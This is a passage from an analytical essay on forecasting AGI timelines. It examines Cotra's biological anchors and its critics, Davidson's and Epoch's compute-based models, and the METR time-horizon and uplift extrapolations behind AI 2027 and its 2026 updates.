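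Reactors take many years to build, so those ordered before 1974 kept coming into operation through the 1980s. World nuclear capacity grew by more than 700% in the 1970s and 140% in the 1980s, then by less than 5% in most of the 1990s. In the United States, the end of growth was visible in new orders about fifteen years before it showed in capacity.

### Hall's argument that policy ended the trends

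In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the engineer J. Storrs Hall argues that usable energy had grown by about 7% a year for three centuries, with roughly 3 points coming from population growth, 2 from greater efficiency and 2 from higher energy use per person. He calls this the Henry Adams curve, after the American historian. In the 1970s, energy use per person stopped rising in the United States. Among the technologies that science fiction writers had predicted, Hall found that those needing a lot of energy were the ones that had mostly failed to arrive.

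He blames this on regulators, lawsuits and a culture that had come to regard energy use as a vice, rather than on any law of physics. Nuclear power is his best example. Reactors became cheaper to build until about 1970 and much more expensive afterwards, although the physics of fission had not changed. France's experience partly supports his view, since its government committed to reactors in 1974 and the country was getting about three quarters of its electricity from them twenty years later.

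Hall's explanation is also plausible for supersonic flight. The American rule of 1973 banned civil supersonic flight over land however quiet the aircraft was, so a manufacturer with a quiet design could not have sold it for flights across the country. For fifty years, companies had little reason to work on one. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. If airlines then buy supersonic aircraft in large numbers, Hall's explanation will be much more convincing.

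Total energy use fits Hall's account badly. If regulation had kept a growing demand for energy from being met, energy should have become scarce and expensive. But in 2000 it cost about what Hudson and Jorgenson had assumed, and Americans bought far less of it than their model predicted. Government efficiency standards did help push demand down, as Hall could reply, but a driver whose car goes twice as far on a gallon can travel the same distance on half the fuel. As Lovins argued in 1976, people want warm rooms and transport rather than energy itself, so living standards can rise while energy use stays flat.

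Concorde also fits his argument poorly. Airlines didn't want it, even though the overland ban did not apply to the Atlantic and two governments had paid for its development. The evidence on nuclear power is mixed. French reactors became more expensive to build as the programme went on, despite steady government support, whereas South Korea later reduced its costs. This suggests that rising costs were avoidable, but that government support alone was not enough to prevent them.

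Policy probably did more to stop the growth of nuclear power than to stop airliners getting faster, and it explains least about total energy use. How much of Hall's argument one accepts makes little difference to judging the old forecasts. A forecaster who extended reactor construction from 1970 was in effect predicting what regulators, lenders and voters would do for the next thirty years.

### Good measurements of changing systems

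Craig and colleagues use a test from James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND for whether a model can support confident predictions. The situation must be observable, its structure must stay constant over time, that structure must also stay constant when conditions outside the model change, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions. Energy use, aircraft speed and reactor construction meet the first and last but not the two about constancy. The amount of electricity Americans used in 1973 and the speed of a 707 are not seriously disputed, so more precise measurements would not have improved the forecasts.

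More years of the same data might not have helped either. The price of oil barely moved between 1950 and 1970, so no statistical method could have estimated from those years how Americans would respond when it quadrupled. When a cause stays constant throughout a series, its effect can't be estimated from that series, and the fitted curve appears to depend on time alone.

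## Finish lines in compute-based forecasts

Even if a trend holds, forecasters need a threshold, or finish line, to get a date for AGI from it. The most detailed attempt to find one for training compute is the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She released it in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that it might contain errors.

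Cotra forecast "transformative AI" rather than AGI. She meant a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast gives the probability that a developer can afford to train such a model by a given year. That probability depends on how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

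### Six estimates of the requirement

The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate the compute required. But it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. Epoch AI describes the six answers she considered.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra thought the raw figure was far too low, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because the figure implied a substantial chance that an existing game-playing program was already transformative. She raised the figure but gave this anchor little weight.

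The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much on average as a nematode worm. The median of 10⁴¹ FLOP equals several thousand operations per second per animal, averaged over some 600 million years.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. The compute needed to train it is

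*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. *D* is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimated from scaling laws. *H* is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. This might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about it, but it could be millions of seconds for a skill that shows results only after months. If *F* is 10¹⁶, *D* is 10¹³ and *H* is one hour, training takes about 4 × 10³² FLOP.

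The genome anchor uses the same formula, with a long horizon and only as many model parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
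| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | none given | 10% |

The next table sorts her main inputs by how she obtained them.

| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall | past trend measured, limit judged |
| Algorithms | halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit | measured for image recognition, then adjusted by judgement |
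| Spending | grows fast until 2025, then doubles every 2 years up to 1% of the largest economy's output | judged, with past megaprojects as a guide |
| Computation in a brain | about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for a comparable model | estimated |
| Training examples | about 10¹³ | estimated from scaling laws for much smaller models |
| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | judged |
| Weights of the anchors | 5% to 30% | judged |

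Combining these gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. It alone changes the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude, and she had no data on what horizon length a transformative model would need.

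### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% probability by 2030.

The change Ajeya Cotra ranked first was to the finish line. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such a model could be smaller, and it would not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. That requirement had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

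Other changes had more to do with evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). At the growth rates in her report, correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed developers a more efficient way to train models, yet they made Cotra's forecast later. She had assumed that the data a model needs grows with the 0.8th power of its parameters, but the results implied that it should grow in direct proportion. Going from GPT-3 to a brain-sized model of 300 trillion parameters would then take about 1,700 times as much data instead of 390 times. Readers objected that finding a more efficient way to train models can't make AGI more distant. The date moved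 later because Cotra's report fixes the size of the model by comparison with a brain. A forecaster who instead fixed the performance required would have moved the date earlier.

### What an order of magnitude is worth

When compute grows fivefold a year, the 13 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchor medians take only about 19 years to cover, because each order takes log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

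The table starts from Grok 4, the largest known training run, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. The second column ignores improvements in algorithms. The third assumes that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020 and will continue to do so, which makes effective compute grow fifteenfold a year. The last column gives the cost of the run in the third column's scenario, assuming costs rise 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million.

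| Anchor | Compute alone (5× a year) | With algorithms (15× a year) | Cost of the run with algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | already passed | under $500 million |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2028 | $11 billion |
| Genome | 2035 | 2029 | $32 billion |
| Medium horizon | 2037 | 2030 | $160 billion |
| Long horizon | 2040 | 2032 | $2.3 trillion |
| Evolution | 2046 | 2036 | $160 trillion |

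The dates are close together, but the costs differ widely. Compute growth alone would reach the medium-horizon line only with a run costing more than $500 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. A small change in the date can therefore separate a run that a company might finance from one that nobody could. Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at three orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon anchor. With that cap, the third column's date moves by only two years, to 2032, but the run costs about $2.6 trillion instead of $160 billion.

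The lifetime anchor has already failed a rough test. Even if algorithms improved only twofold a year after 2020, Grok 4's effective compute was equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above the anchor's median, but Grok 4 was not transformative.

Cotra's dates were later than those in the third column mainly because she expected slower growth. Together, her assumptions imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 on, or one order of magnitude every 2.6 years. Her biggest error was in algorithms, the input she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a study of six image-recognition models, showed that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a halving every two to three years instead, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for training a transformative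 model.

If the compute needed for a given result halves every two and a half years, the gain over ten years is 16-fold. Halving every 16 months gives 180-fold, and Epoch's current estimate of a threefold gain each year gives 59,000-fold. Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction, but the unadjusted measurement would also have been far off. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while progress at the frontier was much faster. The measurement was accurate for image recognition, but Cotra had to judge whether it applied to anything else.

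Some readers noticed early that the algorithm forecast was a weak point in Cotra's model. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued in 2022 that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this instead of ranges.

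### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thinks better inputs would not have made the method work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be plotted. In his view, the brain shows how much computation evolution needed, but this is almost no guide to how much engineers will need, because they use different methods.

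He compares this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it.

Cotra's report does allow for better methods, by lowering the compute requirement every year. Yudkowsky's best argument is a test of this assumption against history. At Cotra's rate, methods improved about fifty-fold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 techniques should have been able to match 2021 systems with fifty times the compute. But in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks a dozen layers deep, and more compute would hardly have helped. An efficiency multiplier can describe improvements to a working method, but it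 is nearly meaningless when researchers invent a new one.

Yudkowsky's complaint is that nobody knew whether a given amount of compute would produce intelligence at all. Pointing out that each order of magnitude changes the date only slightly does not answer this complaint. He includes that reply himself, having his imaginary Moravec say that an error of three orders of magnitude is only about ten years of Moore's law.

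Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report can be useful without identifying how AGI will be built. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* treated the report's dates as a soft upper bound. He argued that by the time someone can afford to train an enormous network by brute force, somebody will have done so or found a cheaper way. New methods would make AGI arrive earlier than the report's dates, as Yudkowsky also expected. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting such a bound.

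The bound holds only if the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at a model that might be called GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design probably would work, given decades of further refinement. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky. OpenAI's latest base models have a clearly lower loss than GPT-4, and newer models are far more capable. But much of the gain in capability came from reasoning training, which was not part of the recipe Yudkowsky was discussing. Nobody has yet built the transformative model.

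Cotra presented her median of 2050 as a rough central estimate, not purely as an upper bound. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she writes that the model probably gives too high a probability in the near term, when something other than compute may be missing, and too low a probability in the long term, when researchers may have found another route. She was open about weighing "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" to reach her estimate, but this means the final date came partly from a judgement outside the model. Treating 2050 as partly an upper bound and partly a central estimate also makes the forecast harder to score. Transformative AI in 2030 would be consistent with an upper bound of 2050, but would count against a forecast that gave it an 8% chance.

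Yudkowsky also mocked the 2020 report's date of 2050 with Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, that his own median was forty years away, and that others had used the same report to reach estimates of fifteen years or less. He added that Moravec's 1988 prediction of strong AI between 2010 and 2020 would look impressive if transformative AI came around 2060. This last argument assumes that Karnofsky's own forecast is about right, so it can't help show that the method works.

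In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten partly credits both Cotra and Yudkowsky. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. But his conclusion that AGI would come before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median. He had argued that if deep learning were too slow to produce AGI by then, researchers would find something better first.

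### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single finish line with a series of them. His model tracks the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI could do, and he defines "takeoff" as the period in which this share rises from 20% to 100%. As AI takes over more tasks, investors spend more on it and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

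Suppose that full automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that increase takes 3.4 years. If help from AI doubled the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, it would take 1.7 years. This help therefore matters most between the two thresholds and does little to bring forward 20% automation.

Davidson's model improves on Cotra's because observers could check its early thresholds before AI reached the last one. But its finish line still depends on judgment. Davidson needed an estimate of the compute required for full automation, for which he drew largely on Cotra's anchors. He also had to judge how much less compute the 20% threshold requires, and how much research speeds up when AI does only part of it. No past trend measures that speedup, because AI had done very little AI research when he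 built the model.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. With these figures, the model predicted AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the method, since correcting a couple of growth rates brings the forecast into line with current opinion. That agreement is weak confirmation, though, because 2030 has not arrived and the people who hold that opinion have seen much of the same data.

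The model's flexibility is another reason for caution. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of Cotra's 2022 updates simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She got an earlier date by changing other assumptions, chiefly the finish line. Anyone who accepts both her less demanding finish line and Crox's growth rates should expect a date before 2030.

### Epoch's direct approach

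The direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed in 2023, estimates compute requirements from a scaling law rather than from the brain. If a model can write paper-length text that experts can't tell from a human researcher's work, it can presumably do much of the thinking behind scientific papers. The scaling law gives an estimate of the compute required to reach that point.

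The link between the two is the part of a model's loss that more training could remove, *L* − *E*. This is also the average amount of evidence, per token, by which a perfect judge reading human text can tell that the model did not write it. To reach odds of nine to one, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence, and so has to read

*k* = 2.2 / (*L* − *E*) tokens

For Chinchilla, *L* − *E* was about 0.25 by DeepMind's published formula, so a perfect judge would need only nine tokens. Human judges need much more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the token count by a slowdown factor.

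The calculation below gives the compute a model would need for its text to pass, under two illustrative slowdown factors and both versions of DeepMind's formula. It assumes that a paper is 10,000 tokens long and that the model trains on 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Slowdown factor | Compute with the 2022 constants (FLOP) | Compute with the 2024 refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁰ |
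| 10 | 5 × 10³⁷ | 1 × 10³⁴ |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for the models of 2022, but their answers differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. The result depends on the tiny gap between the loss and its floor *E*, on how perceptive the judge is, and on the choice of a paper as the right length. Nobody can measure the floor directly. A forecaster could measure how perceptive the judge is with experiments on existing models, but would still have to assume that this stays the same for much better models.

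The direct approach also assumes that imitating a researcher's text amounts to doing the research. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their figure as an upper bound because a model might become transformative by a route that takes less compute than perfect imitation. Training reasoning models is one such route, since developers reward them for correct answers whether or not a person would have written the same steps.

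### How forecasters use these methods now

Few forecasters still defend Cotra's original median. Astral Codex Ten puts the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail. The retrospective also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

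METR's finding that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds does not rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Language models, for example, learn from one token at a time but can complete tasks that take people hours. The anchor also has not been tested yet, because at fifteenfold growth, effective compute in October 2026 is still less than a tenth of the short-horizon median.

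Forecasters still use effective compute to describe how fast AI is progressing, but many, including those behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now define the finish line by what AI systems can do. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the finish line is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a month, at which point AI research might start to speed up substantially. If task length doubled every 170 days, it would reach that line in four years, after growing about 390-fold. The forecast needs no estimate of the brain's computing power, but it still depends on growth in compute. Redwood Research had little confidence in extrapolating four years ahead, partly because that growth would probably start to slow near the end of the period.

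## Finish lines in task-horizon forecasts

The best-known forecast to use time horizons accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the story, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

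The year in the title, 2027, was earlier than the writers' central estimates for AGI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the story's timetable was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland expected AGI later than that. They had nearly finished the story before METR published its time horizons, so 2027 did not come from METR's curve. They used the curve in a separate forecast that they published alongside the story.

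### From a horizon to a date

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* asks when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend. A forecaster who does this needs five inputs:

- the current time horizon, *h*;
- the doubling time, *T*;
- whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones;
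- the horizon, *H*, at which a system counts as a superhuman coder;
- an allowance, *G*, for real work being harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

The other method estimates when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and then adds an estimate of the time from there to real work at an AI company. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, this gave Lifland a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic got 2027, and three forecasters at the company FutureSearch got 2032. Lifland then set his overall forecast at 2030 to allow for factors the method left out.

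If every doubling takes equally long, the first method comes down to

months to the finish line = *T* × log₂(*G* × *H* / *h*)

This calculation starts from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months and makes no adjustment for differences between test tasks and real work. A working month is about 167 hours, 10.4 times the starting horizon, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7 doublings, or about 28 months, and reaching three working years would take about 34 months.

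| Doubling time | One working month | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 21 months | 26 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| 5.5 months | 19 months | 38 months | 47 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | 60 months |

The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the required horizon, because the wait grows in direct proportion to the doubling time but only with the logarithm of the horizon. At a four-month doubling time, tripling the required horizon from one year to three adds about six months. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 5.5 months delays a one-year horizon by ten months, as much as a sixfold increase in the required horizon would. But forecasters disagree by much larger factors about the required horizon than about the doubling time. Doubling times estimated from METR's data range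 from three to seven months, depending on the starting year, while people can reasonably argue for a required horizon of a month or of several years.

The table is also too optimistic for the AI Futures Project's purposes, because the project's later forecasts state the requirement as an 80% horizon. METR put that horizon at about 4 hours for Mythos, and starting there adds two doublings to every entry. If each doubling takes four months, a one-year horizon is reached after three years, in spring 2029.

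Estimates of how much time to add for real work differ widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's suite, which would add four to six months. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam found would add about 20 months. Naam also reports that the gap is growing, which would matter more than its size. If it doubled every year, a four-month doubling time on tests would mean a six-month doubling time on real work. Redwood doesn't see its smaller gap growing quickly.

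Redwood also found that it had erred in the other direction. It had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but it now estimates that they are about 20 times as long. At four months per doubling, the choice between easily checked tasks and typical company tasks can therefore change the forecast date by almost two years.

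### titotal's critique of the accelerating curve

The 2025 forecast gave considerable weight to superexponential growth, in which doublings get shorter. This assumption was the main target of titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had already experimented with the project's code and had distrusted the assumption enough to set its probability to about zero.

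Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A one-year horizon is then 21 months away instead of 28. That looks like a modest change, but the doublings add up to

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it was at the start. On the same assumptions, a system that could manage only one-second tasks would reach a one-year horizon in 36 months. If every doubling took the same time, it would need more than seven years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on the measured starting point.

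Some speed-up is plausible, because someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones did. If AI could do everything people do, however long it took, its time horizon would also have no upper limit, so an exponential curve would have to be wrong eventually. But these points don't establish when the doublings start getting shorter or by how much. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 are weak evidence that this has begun, because the uneven relation between task length and difficulty could explain part of the change.

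In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of the criticism. It thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, and paid titotal $500, but denied that the mistakes made the model bad. It dropped one of its arguments for the speed-up, based on the difference between companies' public and internal models, and admitted that a graph it had posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model. It also conceded that RE-Bench might not belong in the second method. Lifland had revised the model in June 2025, which moved its forecast dates noticeably but not greatly later. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

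*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to how closely a forecast curve has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. That criticism seems fair for small mismatches, but it doesn't justify the accelerating curve, because past data can't distinguish a curve that reaches infinity in 40 months from one that never does.

The AI Futures Project made a larger change in December 2025, when it replaced the old forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the project now expected AI to help less with research before that point. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses time horizons to estimate how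 much effective compute an automated coder would require, then estimates when a company will have that much.

### Three updates in 2026

The project revised its dates in April, August and November 2026. The November forecast was for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

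| Update | Change in dates | New measurements | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | METR's revised suite and results for three new models | which trend to extend; Kokotajlo's required horizon |
| August | slightly earlier | staff surveys, company revenue, a test of research skill | new finish lines; allowances for errors in the model |
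| November | superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 (Lifland); "likely" in 2027 (all) | METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up | how far the speed-up will continue |

Most of the first revision, in April, came from data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend, and that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Lifland's change shortens a six-year wait to just under five years, which accounts for about a year of his total shift of roughly a year and a half.

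Kokotajlo also cut, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. In a rough estimate from the first table, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by 19 months, close to his actual shift. The lower requirement, which was not based on any measurement, accounts for six to nine of those months, or about a third to a half, depending on which change is applied first.

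In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons: it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagreed strongly about how much the doublings would speed up. They added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave the most weight to uplift.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. With no help from AI it is 1, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

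The finish line matters less here, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The current uplift is uncertain and affects the date more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey. The forecast date is spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with 4.

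The doubling time is not much more certain. Anthropic staff had earlier reported an uplift of 1.25, and the rise to 4 in seven months implies a doubling every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, first because the model behind the later figure was unusually good, and then partly in deference to colleagues' impressions.

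For the revenue method, the project estimated that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It then guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since he says he chose the inputs without calculating the results. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

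Each of them then adjusted the model's answer. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. They also stated that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts harder to score, because a missed date won't count against them if governments or companies have slowed development.

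In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. In August he had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

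They tried several ways of getting from the acceleration to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
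| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. P-Zero Research has begun to test it on eight tasks from AI development, comparing models with 24 human experts. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the models' score has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, and that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline. The test covers experiments and their results but not the choice of problem, which may be harder to automate.

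The earliest date in the table is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding the great majority of the model's simulated futures and keeping the few with unusually fast acceleration. The median of those runs depends on the model's most extreme settings, and the researchers accept that the model had gone wrong somewhere. The dates moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower speed-up in May.

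The other methods avoid this problem, but several draw on Anthropic's own surveys and ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate sources would be. METR also said it would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small speed-up on its own similar measure.

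In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks forecasters should have made a large part of it months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. If he is right, part of the November move was a delayed change of judgement that METR's report triggered.

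None of the simple extrapolations in November started from METR's time horizons. Within nineteen months of *AI 2027*, the project had gone from extrapolating task length to extrapolating uplift and research taste. Lifland's comparison of old forecasts shows how quickly judgments of a method can change. In August he thought his 2030 estimate for a superhuman coder looked better than the December 2028 date from his 2025 model. By November he expected the more advanced superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which made even the model's date look late.

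### How close this comes to Simon's reasoning

Simon looked at what a few programs could do and concluded that it took only moderate extrapolation to get from there to much greater abilities. Kokotajlo did something similar when, after seeing Opus 4.6, he cut the horizon required before a company can do without its engineers. Nobody can measure that horizon, because no company has reached that point.

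A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* raises a version of Bar-Hillel's objection against the method based on RE-Bench, arguing that people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps when AI closes the ones on the list. The reply was that earlier tests had been more obviously far from the finish line, with the concession that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence. The concession weakens the reply, because the early researchers who saw great chess as the core of human intellect did not think chess was obviously far from the finish line.

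Here, unlike in Simon's forecast, judgement enters at a known place and readers can calculate its effect. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo was wrong to cut the requirement can restore the three years and add six to nine months. Simon's ten years did not come from a calculation, so his readers could only accept or reject them. The AI Futures Model also gave probabilities for events a few months away. When one of them turned out badly, the model's makers reported the miss within days of METR's report, whereas Simon's audience had to wait until 1967 to see whether he was right.

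This advantage disappears if time horizons measure the wrong thing. In August the project wrote that perhaps no finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. A system might complete year-long tasks that come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, but be unable to decide what a company should build next. Restoring the three years would not fix that mistake. Uplift has a clearer finish line because it refers to the company's actual work, but the evidence for it is much weaker. METR timed engineers while they worked, and Anthropic asked its staff how much faster they thought AI had made them.

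## How trend-based AI forecasts have scored so far

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides a baseline for judging recent forecasts. It analyses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

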